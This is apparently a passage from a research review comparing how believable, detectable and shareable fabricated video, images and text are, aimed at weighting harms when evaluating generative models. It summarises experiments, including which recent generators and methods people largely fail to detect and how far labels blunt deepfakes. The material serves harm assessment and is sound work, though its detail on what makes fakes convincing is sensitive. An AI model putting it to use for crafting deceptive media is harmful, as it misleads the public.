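*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites recent large studies that found only a small persuasive advantage for video in political messaging.

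### Experiments with false content

False rumours on WhatsApp have led to mob killings in India, some after doctored videos circulated. Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021), in *Seeing Is Believing*, investigated whether the video format was partly to blame. They showed 180 people in and around Delhi and Patna one of three false stories as a WhatsApp message, in text, audio or video. One claimed that a factory was making rice out of plastic, another that villagers had caught a terrorist disguised as a clothes seller, and the third that the politician Arvind Kejriwal had campaigned while drunk.

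People rated the stories' credibility on a scale from 1 to 7, with averages of 4.58 for video, 3.94 for audio and 3.87 for text. The gap between video and text is about 0.43 SD. When asked whether the story was real, 58% of the video group said yes, compared with 33% of the text group. Those percentages alone would imply a modality weight of nearly 1.8, but each group had only about 60 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 42 percentage points.

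The results also give some support to the realism heuristic. About 26% of the people who saw a video mentioned its realism as a reason for believing the story, compared with 15% of those who read the text. Video had an advantage among people who cared little about the subject, but text and audio seemed more credible to those who cared a lot. In a statistical test, perceived realism explained the advantage of video only among people who cared little.

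The choice of stories favoured video, because the researchers took existing video hoaxes and turned them into text and audio. A factory worker feeding plastic sheets into a machine is striking to watch, but a written account of the clip may be less convincing than a rumour written as text from the start.

Toder Alon, Rahimi and Tahar (2025), in *Media Modalities and the Spread of Fake News*, found a somewhat smaller advantage. They showed 456 Israelis a false post about climate change, either as text, as text with a still image such as a graph, or as a one-minute narrated video with text. On a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"), the average ratings were:

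- 2.64 for text alone
- 2.79 for text with an image
- 3.06 for video with text.

The advantage of video over text was about 0.30 SD and statistically significant. The image's advantage over text was about 0.11 SD and not significant, though with about 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Most people doubted the post in every format, since all three averages are below the middle of the scale. Video did not significantly increase people's willingness to share the post.

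The realism heuristic is a less plausible explanation here, because a narrated presentation of climate data does not look like an event the viewer is witnessing. Participants found the video more useful for understanding the issue, and this statistically accounted for its higher perceived accuracy. As in India, the format had less effect on people who were highly involved with the subject.

The advantage can also appear in some parts of an experiment and not others. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans mocked-up news articles containing false claims. One article claimed that a missile had hit flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014, and another claimed that Russia and Ukraine had reached a peace deal. Some participants saw only text, some saw the text with an AI-generated still image, and others saw it with a real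 video taken out of context.

For the claim about flight MH370, format made no difference to credibility. For the claim about Ukraine, the video was more credible than the text and, less clearly, more credible than the AI image. Hameleers and van der Meer also found that fact-checks reduced credibility by about the same amount in every format. If that holds more widely, fabricated videos are no harder to correct than other formats, at least among people who see the correction, so evaluations need not give them a higher weight for that reason.

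Two earlier experiments found no advantage for video. Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, tested political deepfakes and "cheapfakes", which are videos altered with simple editing and without AI. People found neither more credible than the same disinformation in text.

The evidence on still images is mixed too. *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites two experiments in which images made claims seem truer. In one, people found fake science news more credible as an image containing a short excerpt of text than as plain text. The image was essentially a picture of words, so it can't have seemed more credible because it showed the event. Perhaps it looked more like a screenshot from a real publication.

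### A deepfake that people doubted but still learned from

All of these experiments treat credibility as a sign of how much harm a fake might do. Weikmann and colleagues' results cast doubt on that. In 2023 they showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a social media post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The original was a genuine interview clip about Christian values in Europe. The other three versions claimed that she particularly welcomed Christian refugees from Ukraine, and they conveyed this in different ways:

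- The decontextualised version kept the genuine clip and put the false claim in the caption.
- The cheapfake had the same caption and added audio of von der Leyen from other interviews.
- The deepfake also had the false caption, but used a voice imitator and an app that changed her lip movements, so that she appeared to make the claim herself.

Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how credible the post was, how far they agreed that von der Leyen favoured giving preference to Christian refugees, and how much integrity she had.

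| Version | Credibility of the post | Agreement with the false claim | Von der Leyen's integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.37 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The deepfake was by far the least credible version, but people who saw it agreed with the false claim about 0.30 SD more than those who saw the genuine post, and rated von der Leyen's integrity about 0.30 SD lower. Weikmann and colleagues tested whether credibility explained the false belief and found no sign that it did. They suggest that seeing and hearing von der Leyen say the words affected people's memory, and that their doubts about the video did not cancel this effect.

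This is a reason not to set a modality weight from credibility ratings alone, but it doesn't show that video misleads people more than text, because no group read the claim without a video. The closest substitute is the genuine clip with the false caption, where the falsehood was entirely in writing. People who saw that version scored 3.87 on the false belief, compared with 4.01 for the deepfake, a difference of about 0.07 SD that was not statistically significant. The written caption may therefore have produced most of the false belief.

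The measure of false belief was a single question closely related to what the altered posts said, so some participants may have answered it by recalling the post instead of stating their own view. The posts had no significant effect on three broader beliefs, such as whether EU rules give refugees from Christian countries special advantages.

Other research, however, suggests that doubt offers limited protection. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a week-long 2021 study of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised the videos were fake. For text, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. People may distrust the source of a message and still respond to its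 content, whatever the modality.

### Why the results differ

When video was measurably more believable, the size of its advantage was fairly consistent. Wittenberg and colleagues found advantages of 0.26 and 0.28 SD with genuine clips, and the experiments on climate change and WhatsApp rumours gave about 0.30 and 0.43 SD. The last two studies were small enough that their true effects could easily be the same as the first two. It is harder to explain why the advantage sometimes disappears.

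The effect of video depends partly on the subject of the false claim. Hameleers and van der Meer suggest that video helped the false claim about Ukraine because the war was prominent and polarising, and plausible footage existed. Television had shown the two presidents many times, so a clip of them could pass as evidence of a peace deal, but viewers had no reason to expect footage of a missile hitting flight MH370. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment compared only two subjects, which differed in many other ways.

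It also seems to conflict with the findings from India and Israel, where video helped least among people who cared about the subject. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because a participant may not care about a prominent subject. But an evaluator could not yet use them to predict whether a fabricated video about, say, a bank failure would have a large advantage over text.

The quality of the video matters at least as much. The clearest advantages over text come from genuine footage, or from hoaxes that had already circulated as videos, whereas Hameleers's deepfakes had no advantage. Wegmann and colleagues found that a synthetic face and voice reduced credibility by about 0.5 SD, more than the advantage of roughly 0.27 SD that Wittenberg and colleagues found for real video. If the two effects simply added up, a deepfake of that quality would be less believable than a transcript.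 This comparison is rough because the two studies used different material and questions, but it shows how visible flaws could cancel the benefit of video.

Wegmann and colleagues made their deepfake in 2023 from a face animation only 256 pixels wide. Current generators leave fewer visible flaws, so the penalty should be smaller, and fabricated video may come closer to the full advantage of real footage. But growing awareness of AI could reduce that advantage. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found that informing people about generative AI made them less inclined to believe news.

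The Ukraine video was an authentic clip with a false story attached. Like a hoax built on a real photograph, it is weak evidence about the marginal risk of a video generator. A generator adds danger mainly when no suitable footage exists, as with a ministry explosion that never happened.

Finally, the experiments measured different things. Wittenberg and colleagues asked whether a speaker had really made a statement, Toder Alon and colleagues whether a claim was true, and Weikmann and colleagues what people believed about a politician afterwards. The same video can score high on one measure and low on another. Someone who watches the fabricated explosion might rate the footage as fake and still believe that the ministry had been attacked in some way. Researchers who asked only about the footage would count that person as not deceived.

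## Can people tell a fabricated video from a fabricated text?

People trying to tell real political speeches from fabricated ones do much better with video than with a transcript, at least when the deepfakes date from 2023 or earlier. This works against video's advantage of being more believable than text. But viewers catch deepfakes by noticing flaws, and some generators released in 2025 and 2026 leave hardly any visible ones.

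### Why an extra channel cuts both ways

Someone who reads that a ministry has exploded can inspect only the claim and its source. A video of the explosion adds smoke, noise and a shaking camera, which all look like evidence, but the hoaxer has to get every one of them right. If the sound reaches a distant camera at the same instant as the flash, or a wall falls while its windows stay intact, a viewer may reject the whole report.

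In an experiment by Wegmann and colleagues, viewers suspected digital alteration more often when a presenter's face and voice were both synthetic (54%) than when only the face (42%) or only the voice (32%) was. Viewers who suspected alteration also tended to find the video less credible (a correlation of −0.40).

### Sensitivity and the lean towards "real"

The share of fakes that people catch is a poor measure on its own, because someone who calls everything fake catches all of them. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates two things. Sensitivity is how well a person tells fake from real, and the criterion is the person's general lean towards one answer. The usual measure of sensitivity is d-prime:

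*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of fakes that a person calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items they call fake. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.7) = 0.52 and *z*(0.3) = −0.52. Someone who is guessing has a *d′* of 0.

Suppose Ana calls 70% of fabricated clips fake, but also 30% of real ones. Her *d′* is 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.04. Ben is more suspicious and calls 85% of fabricated clips and 50% of real ones fake, so his *d′* is 1.04 − 0 = 1.04. Ben catches more fabricated clips than Ana, but he also rejects more real ones, and he is no better at telling the two apart.

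The criterion, *c*, is minus half the *sum* of the same two *z* values. It is 0 for Ana and −0.52 for Ben. When the task is to detect fakes, a negative value means a person leans towards answering "fake", and a positive value means they lean towards "real".

Modality could affect sensitivity, which is how well people distinguish authentic from fabricated content, or the criterion, which is how readily they call something real. Visible flaws in a video raise sensitivity. The realism heuristic, the tendency to trust content more when it resembles the real world, would make people more likely to call any clip real, whether authentic or fabricated.

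### Political speeches in seven formats

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people detect fabricated speeches in text, audio and video, using five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. Experiment 1a used 32 short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them real. To make the other half, the researchers wrote scripts, recorded voice actors reading them, and used software to match the presidents' lips in real footage to the new words. The 501 participants saw the speeches in a random mix of seven formats. They knew that half were fabricated, and they learned after each answer whether they had been right.

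In Experiment 1b, another 41,313 people found the test online and took it. The table shows how often each group was right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Format | Experiment 1a | Experiment 1b |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% |
| Silent video | 64% | 65% (both silent formats) |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 65% (both silent formats) |
| Audio, with or without subtitles | 81% | 74% |
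| Video with sound and subtitles | 85% | 82% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% |

Sound helped people detect fabrications far more than pictures did. This may be due more to the use of voice actors than to sound itself, because most Americans know both presidents' voices well and can easily hear an imitation.

Experiment 2 tested this with better pictures and two soundtracks for each fabricated speech, one from a voice actor and one from software trained on the president's voice. The 302 participants identified 83% of the deepfakes with an actor's voice but only 72% of those with synthetic speech. They recognised 86% of the real speeches, so *d′* was about 2.0 with the actor and 1.7 with synthetic speech. People could still tell the difference fairly well, but improving the audio alone had removed part of their advantage.

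Experiment 3 compared the formats again using the synthetic voices, with 1,006 participants. Accuracy was 58% for transcripts, 65% for audio and 74% for video with sound. Audio's advantage over transcripts shrank from 24 percentage points to 7, but video was still clearly the easiest format to judge.

The same experiment shows why the criterion needs separate attention. Some participants saw 16 fabricated speeches out of 20 and others saw 4, but they were not told how many were fabricated. Those who saw more fakes answered "fake" less readily. Their accuracy was 7.2 points higher on real speeches and 5.8 points lower on fabricated ones, while overall accuracy did not change significantly. Groh and colleagues suggest that people do not expect fakes to be so common and are reluctant to call nearly everything fake.

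#### A false voice with a perfect picture

In Experiment 4, the one most informative about better generators, Groh and colleagues took genuine footage of the presidents and replaced only the sound, using a voice actor reading the same words. The 206 participants either heard the audio alone or watched the video with it, and had to say whether the voice was the president's.

Listeners identified the actor about 85% of the time and the real president 76% of the time. When they also saw the genuine picture, they identified the actor about 75% of the time and the president 84% of the time. The picture hardly changed how well they could tell the voices apart (*d′* is about 1.7 in both cases), but it made them readier to accept a voice as the president's. The criterion moved from −0.17, a slight lean towards "actor", to +0.17, a slight lean towards "president". With the picture, about 25% of the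 false voices passed as real, 1.65 times as many as the 15% that passed without it.

This is an example of the realism heuristic when the picture has no flaws to offset it. But the comparison is between audio and video, so it can't establish how to weigh video against text.

#### When nobody asks

Participants who know they are taking a test look for fakes, so in Experiment 5 Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each speech, then counted the answers that expressed suspicion.

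People voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. The figures were 13.0% and 8.6% for audio, and 7.3% and 4.8% for transcripts. People were again most likely to notice a fabrication in video. But they didn't comment on the authenticity of about two thirds of the deepfake videos, although people who were looking for fakes had caught the same kind fairly easily.

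### What a bare transcript leaves out

The low scores on transcripts do not measure how well people spot fabricated text in general. A transcript without a source leaves the reader with one clue, whether the words sound like the president. Groh and colleagues deliberately made that clue unreliable by balancing speeches that fitted the presidents' public views with speeches that contradicted them, so one would expect accuracy near 50%.

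Outside a test, a false report appears with an account name, a date, perhaps a link, and replies from other readers, all of which can expose it or make it more believable. A test without sources can't measure either effect. Nothing in the wording of the 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House showed that it was false, and people believed it because it came from a news agency's account.

People who can't tell real transcripts from invented ones aren't necessarily deceived, since they might believe all of them or none. To set a weight for each modality, an evaluator needs the share of people who accept the fake in each format. That share depends on how readily people judge anything to be real (the criterion) as well as how well they distinguish real from fake (*d′*). Groh and colleagues make a similar distinction between discernment and belief.

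Groh and colleagues' results are still compatible with the advantage that Wittenberg and colleagues found for genuine clips, because people also recognised real speeches more often when they could watch them. An earlier experiment with six political deepfakes, which Groh and colleagues cite, found no difference in how well people told real from fake in video, audio and text, so video did not always help, even with this generation of fakes.

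### Generators from 2025 and 2026

Groh and colleagues' main deepfakes changed the speaker's mouth and voice in real footage. Newer generators create the whole scene from a written description or a still image. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could recognise such clips, using seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Each clip was a silent, five-second video of one person speaking. The participants, an estimated 118 students, also judged clips from two collections of deepfakes made mostly with older methods such as face swaps.

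Participants caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the older collections, but only 52.6% of those in the new one. Their accuracy on real clips hardly differed (76.0% for the new collection), so the drop was not due to a greater tendency to call clips real.

The table lists this result with others. The *d′* values are calculated from each study's average shares, except those for faces and voices, which are averages of individual scores.

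| Fabricated material | Source | Fakes caught | Real items recognised | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lip-synced speeches, voice actor | Groh and colleagues, Experiment 1a | 87% | 85% | 2.16 |
| Lip-synced speeches, synthetic voice | Groh and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 72% | 86% | 1.66 |
| Face swaps and animated faces | Shykula and colleagues | 74.5% | 75.5% | 1.35 |
| Fully generated speakers | Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 |
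| Clips from Runway's Gen-4.5 | Runway | 56.1% | 58.0% | 0.36 |
| Clips from Google's Veo 3 | Sarfraz and colleagues | 43% | 64% | 0.18 |
| Still faces | Ivory and colleagues | 57% | 74% | 0.85 |
| Cloned voices | Ivory and colleagues | 51% | 56% | 0.20 |

The rows differ in length, subject, sound and audience, so they do not show a clear trend. But in the study by Shykula and colleagues, the same people judged old and new fakes under the same conditions, and *d′* was more than 40% lower for the new ones.

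The video company Runway tested its own model, so it had an interest in viewers scoring low. Viewers were right 58–65% of the time about clips of people, but only 45–47% of the time about clips of animals and architecture. Research on talking-head videos may therefore overstate how well people would spot a fabricated explosion at a building, as in the ministry example.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of nature, historical scenes and film-like scenes. The viewers failed to identify more than half of the Veo 3 clips as generated, and they recognised only about 48% of the real nature footage as real. Familiarity with generated scenery seems to make people trust real scenery less.

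#### Faces and voices

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, asked 172 young adults to judge whether faces and voices were real or AI-generated. Participants saw each face for 2.75 seconds and could play each voice once. They did better with faces than with voices. They leaned towards answering "real" for both, more strongly for faces (a criterion of 0.24, against 0.07 for voices, with positive values meaning a bias towards "real"). Skill at one task barely predicted skill at the other.

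The result for voices differs sharply from the 81% that Groh and colleagues recorded for audio. Cloning software has improved since Experiment 1a, which used voice actors, but the speakers in the newer study were also strangers reading a standard passage, and listeners don't know how a stranger should sound. They might still detect a clone of a famous politician, but probably not one of an unknown eyewitness.

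#### Have the flaws gone?

People have detected some fabricated videos, but their success depends heavily on the generator and how someone uses it. Participants in a study by Shykula and colleagues recognized 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 75.2% of those from Wan 2.6 as fake, about the same as for older face swaps. They recognized only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3, a freely downloadable model, made from a real video's opening frame. They also called 24.0% of real clips fake, so they could hardly tell these LTX clips from real ones (*d′* ≈ 0.04).

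A generator's overall quality does not reliably predict how easily people identify its videos as fabricated. Of the seven generators, Grok Imagine scored highest in a ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis, yet its clips were the easiest to identify. Viewers may prefer a polished clip and still recognise it as artificial. An evaluator would have to measure detection for each model and each way of using it, since LTX 2.3's clips were considerably easier to identify (45.4%) when the model worked from text alone.

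Sarfraz and colleagues had found the opposite. The easiest fakes to catch in their study were clips that an earlier model from the same company, Lightricks, had animated from a still image. Participants caught 79% of them. The drop from 79% to 25% doesn't measure progress, because the subjects and viewers were different and there were only six such clips. But it does show how quickly a rule of thumb such as "animated photographs look wrong" can become useless.

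In other recent tests, people were better at spotting fakes. The 80 participants in *FakeParts* (2025) judged 75.3% of clips correctly, although they had more trouble with subtle edits to real footage. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers reliably identified AI-generated material and did best when they had visual cues. However, they compared items in pairs, which is easier than judging a single clip in a feed.

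If the remaining flaws disappear, the effect of modality could reverse. A clumsy video is easier to reject than a sentence making the same claim because its flaws give it away. Without those flaws, the video could have the full believability advantage of genuine footage. It would then be correct to give video a weight below 1 for a weak generator and above 1 for a strong one. This is still a prediction, because none of these tests of newer generators included a text version, and most of them removed the sound.

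### Warnings that a video is fake

A label might tell viewers that a video is fake when they can't detect it themselves. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested how much such warnings help. In two of their three experiments, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional official admitting that he had taken a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning, either that deepfakes exist or that this video was one. Clark and Lewandowsky also showed the specific warning before real recordings of actors performing the same scripts.

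The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason, in the two experiments that tested both real recordings and deepfakes.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
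| Influencer, real recording | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

When slot machine noise covered Carter's incriminating words, only 10.4% judged him guilty on the basis of the video. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty, so disbelief in the warning does not explain the remaining influence.

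The fictional setting may explain part of this. Carter exists only in the video, so participants may have judged him as they would a film character, who is guilty if the film shows him confessing. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A warning might work better if the fabricated video showed a real minister, about whom viewers already know something.

No one read the confession as text, and other research has shown that people keep using written information after they learn it is false. The lingering influence of a labelled deepfake therefore doesn't by itself justify weighting video more heavily, though it does give evaluators reason not to assume that a label removes all the harm of a fake.

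Adding further grounds for doubt may not help much. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes an experiment in which a fabricated witness accused someone of a crime, and attacking the witness's credibility did not strengthen the warning. Petrova (2026) found in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to politicians' reputations. A full explanation afterwards can do better. When Murphy and colleagues followed up their experiment on fabricated political scandals with 300 people, they found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories after debriefing, but few people who see a deepfake online will be debriefed by a researcher.

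### Dismissing real footage as fake

Video generators can also do harm by making real footage easier to deny. A politician caught on camera can claim the recording is a deepfake. Researchers call the benefit of such a lie the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as misinformation, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a made-up statement in which the politician called the story misinformation and either said that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed political opponents. In two of the experiments, run in February 2021 and November 2022, some participants watched the original video and others read a transcript.

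Among people who read a transcript, a denial that stressed uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.19 standard deviations (SD) in 2021 and 0.24 SD in 2022. A denial that blamed opponents raised it by 0.15 and 0.21 SD. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of those who read the transcript without a denial opposed the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read one of the denials.

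After a video, the same strategies failed, except for blaming opponents in the 2022 experiment, which raised support by 0.14 SD. Schiff and colleagues note that this experiment took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and that by then only 8% of people had not heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in 2021.

The wording of the politician's denials may have exaggerated the gap between formats. The politician called the text story false but called the video a deepfake, which implies that somebody made the effort to fabricate it. Some participants may have found that claim harder to believe for reasons unrelated to how convincing video is.

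Genuine video was therefore strong evidence when convincing fakes were rare, but that may be changing. In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, a false warning about a real recording reduced the share of people who judged the official guilty from 89.7% to 65.8%, though it had little effect for the influencer. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a study of 100 people, reports that watching realistic AI videos disrupts confidence in authentic ones.

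A modality weight can't easily account for this harm. The politician doesn't need to generate anything, because it is enough that voters know a machine could have made the recording. The damage comes from convincing fake video being widely available, so an evaluator would have to consider it when deciding whether to release a model, rather than when scoring individual outputs.

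## Do images and video spread further than text?

Posts with pictures or video usually get more reposts than posts without them, sometimes two or three times as many. But the people who post videos, and the events they film, differ from those behind other posts, so these counts can't establish that a fabricated video of an explosion would reach more people than a sentence reporting it. The gap nearly disappears when researchers ask people what they would share. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, video raised willingness to share by only 0.08 standard deviations over a transcript. In a few trials, researchers posted the same material in more than one form and the visual versions spread further, but the material was medical research, not a hoax.

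### Engagement with visual posts

Some of the largest figures come from marketing research. In *Using Images to Increase Social Media Engagement*, Li and Xie (2021) summarise their analysis of tweets about air travel and sport utility vehicles (SUVs). After adjusting for the fact that users choose which tweets get a picture, they found that including an image raised retweets by an average of 119% for air travel and 213% for SUVs. Likes rose by 87% and 151%, respectively.

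Webb Williams and Casas (2019) found in *Images that Matter* that tweets about Black Lives Matter and a protest called ShutdownA14 spread further if they had images, especially images that evoked enthusiasm or fear. They collected about 150,000 tweets from one week in April 2015 and labelled 9,500 images by hand. They chose the protest before they knew whether it would take off, so their result does not rest on a few photographs that had already become famous.

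The best data on false content come from X, formerly Twitter. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analysed 91,452 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025. All had a Community Note, a correction that users write and that X displays once raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Posts with an image got 30% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with a video got 54% more. These figures are adjusted for the month and the account's age, verification status, follower count and number of accounts followed.

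These differences are much smaller than the ones for airlines and SUVs, but they may understate the gap, because false text posts that hardly anyone noticed would rarely have received a note. However, images had no significant effect on impressions, the number of times X showed a post to someone. Based on these data, an evaluator would give images a weight of about 1 if counting how many people saw a false claim, or 1.3 if counting reposts.

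### Who posts, what they film and what the platform shows

If the ministry really had exploded, the people with footage would be those standing outside, while the people writing about it would include thousands who had only heard the news. People also tend to film the more dramatic events. Adjusting for follower numbers doesn't remove either of these differences between posts with footage and posts without it.

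Webb Williams and Casas addressed part of this problem by controlling for things that often appear in protest pictures and for other explanations of why pictures might mobilise people, and images still had an advantage. They attribute it to images provoking stronger emotions than text. But a photograph of a cheering crowd and a tweet announcing a meeting time differ in subject as well as form.

An experiment can separate the two. In *The Potential of Twitter Images for Galvanizing Citizens to Collective Action*, Baş and Grabe showed white participants tweets about Black Lives Matter protests that contained only an image or only text. Both kinds included tweets meant to provoke anger, tweets meant to suggest that action works, and neutral tweets. The image tweets were no better than the text tweets at making people intend to act. Intending to join a protest is a bigger step than reposting,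 so this result does not contradict the Twitter data, but it weakens the idea that images have a general power to mobilise people.

A picture's effect on engagement also depends on the platform and how it displays the picture. Li and Xie found that tweets with only a link to a picture got less engagement than tweets with text alone. If pictures spread because of their content, a link to one should have helped at least a little. An embedded picture takes up space in the feed and draws the attention of people scrolling past, which may account for much of its advantage. Pictures with human faces raised engagement by 38% to 291% on Twitter but had no such effect on Instagram, where faces are very common.

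The effect of ranking is harder to study from outside. If a platform's algorithm favours video, a video will collect more views and reposts even if each viewer is no more inclined to share it. Exposure and sharing do seem to diverge in the X data, where posts from verified accounts got more impressions but fewer reposts and likes, other things being equal. Drolsbach and Pröllochs attribute this to X promoting those accounts. A boost for video would add to the harm, since more people would see the hoax. However, the boost would come from the platform, not the model, and the platform could remove it overnight. An evaluation weight that included it would need revising whenever the algorithm changed.

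### The same research in different forms

Medical journals have run the best-controlled tests of actual sharing, because they want readers and can tweet the same article several times. In *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Views*, Oska, Lerma and Topf (2020) had a journal's account tweet each of 40 articles on kidney disease in three forms, two weeks apart and in random order. One tweet gave only the citation, one added a figure from the article, and one added a visual abstract, a graphic summary of the question, methods and findings. This kept the account, its audience and the article the same in all three conditions.

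| Average per tweet | Citation only | With a figure | With a visual abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 639 | 732 | 1,351 |
| Retweets | 0.95 | 1.30 | 3.68 |
| Retweets per 1,000 views | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Clicks on the article link | 8.1 | 6.7 | 9.0 |

The visual abstract nearly quadrupled retweets. The tweet got about 2.1 times as many views, and the share of viewers who retweeted it was about 1.8 times as large (2.1 × 1.8 ≈ 3.9). These two effects are linked, since each retweet brings new views. An ordinary figure increased retweets much less, and because articles averaged only about one retweet each, its small advantage over the bare citation could be chance.

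If the image format alone explained the result, the figure should have done nearly as well as the visual abstract. The visual abstract also had an unfair advantage over the citation because it included the study's findings. Two of the researchers had large Twitter followings and posted about some of the articles without any fixed rule, which may have affected the totals.

*Beyond Journals* (Hoffberg, Huggins and colleagues, 2020) compared more closely matched content. The researchers tweeted 50 papers, most of them on veterans' mental health and suicide prevention, once with a visual abstract and once with a screenshot of the written abstract. Both tweets thus contained an image summarising the findings. The visual abstracts got significantly more views, retweets and link clicks. This is the best evidence here that visual presentation itself helps content spread, although a screenshot of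 dense scientific prose is a weak comparison. Li and Xie found that screenshots attracted less engagement than amateur or professional photographs.

The size of the effect may depend on novelty. In an earlier trial with 44 articles from *Annals of Surgery*, visual abstracts increased retweets eightfold. Oska and colleagues found a smaller increase, and suggest this may be because such graphics had become common. Fabricated video could likewise attract less attention as it becomes more common in feeds.

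More sharing did not always lead to more reading. Link clicks barely changed in the kidney trial, and *The Use of Twitter by Medical Journals*, a literature review, cites two studies in which visual abstracts did not increase reading of the full article. This may disappoint a journal, but a hoaxer doesn't need clicks, because the picture of the burning ministry conveys the whole false claim in the feed.

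### AI-made posts on X

None of these trials used AI-generated material. Drolsbach and Pröllochs did study it, and their analysis partly separates the effect of AI origin from that of media type by estimating both in the same statistical model. They used a language model to classify whether each Community Note described the post as AI-generated, which identified 4,577 such posts, or 5%. AI-made posts got about 11% more reposts, 34% more likes and 10% more impressions than other misleading posts with the same type of media and similar accounts.

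The effects multiply in this model, so an AI-made video would get about 1.11 × 1.54 ≈ 1.7 times as many reposts as an ordinary misleading post without media. Most of that increase comes from the video format. Reposts and impressions rose by almost the same percentage for AI-made posts, so people who saw them were hardly more likely than usual to repost them.

The model has no interaction term to let the effect of AI origin differ between text, images and video, so it estimates one percentage effect for all three. It therefore can't show whether AI origin increases the spread of false videos more than that of false text. The data could hardly have shown this anyway, because they include very little text identified as AI-written. Of the AI-made posts, 56% contained an image and 37% a video, and the 7% without media mostly linked to AI content elsewhere or reposted it. Any AI-written text that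 the note-writers failed to recognise is counted in the comparison group.

The AI labels are also noisy. When three research assistants checked 400 posts, they rated 75% of those labelled AI-made as AI-generated, but also 22% of the others. Such errors usually make a difference look smaller than it is, so the true effect of AI origin on reposts could be larger than 11%.

### Suspicion, certainty and willingness to share

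People may be less willing to share a picture if they suspect it is AI-made. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) showed 30 posts to each of 785 participants, nearly all from the United States, India and Singapore. Some posts were human-made, and others were produced with tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The more likely participants thought it was that a post came from AI, the less they believed it and the less they wanted to share it.

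Participants were much better at spotting AI material in social media posts with text and visuals (*d′* = 2.83) than in text-only posts (*d′* = 0.87), often because the picture and the words did not match. These results imply that adding a generated picture to a false claim could reduce sharing, but this effect depends on visible flaws, and image generators have improved since.

People were sometimes willing to share posts even when they thought the posts were AI-made. Shen and colleagues compared two sets of 50 posts that people thought almost certainly AI-made, with an average rating of about 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Willingness to share averaged 0.65 in one set and 0.05 in the other. The posts in the first set had a stronger emotional effect, and their words and pictures fitted together better. But the researchers picked the sets for their high and low sharing scores, and only three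 to five people rated each post, so some of that gap is due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show how often people share posts they believe are AI-made.

Certainty seems to matter as well as suspicion. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. After each video, participants judged whether it was AI-generated, said how certain they were, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to send it to family or friends. Their average certainty (63.7%) was close to their average accuracy (62.5%), but the least accurate quarter were overconfident, with 62% certainty and only 45% accuracy.

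People whose certainty exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share. An excess of about 21 percentage points (one standard deviation) was associated with a 0.33-point increase on the seven-point scale, where the average answer was 2.44. These overconfident people were more willing to share videos they took to be human-made, but less willing to share those they took to be AI-generated.

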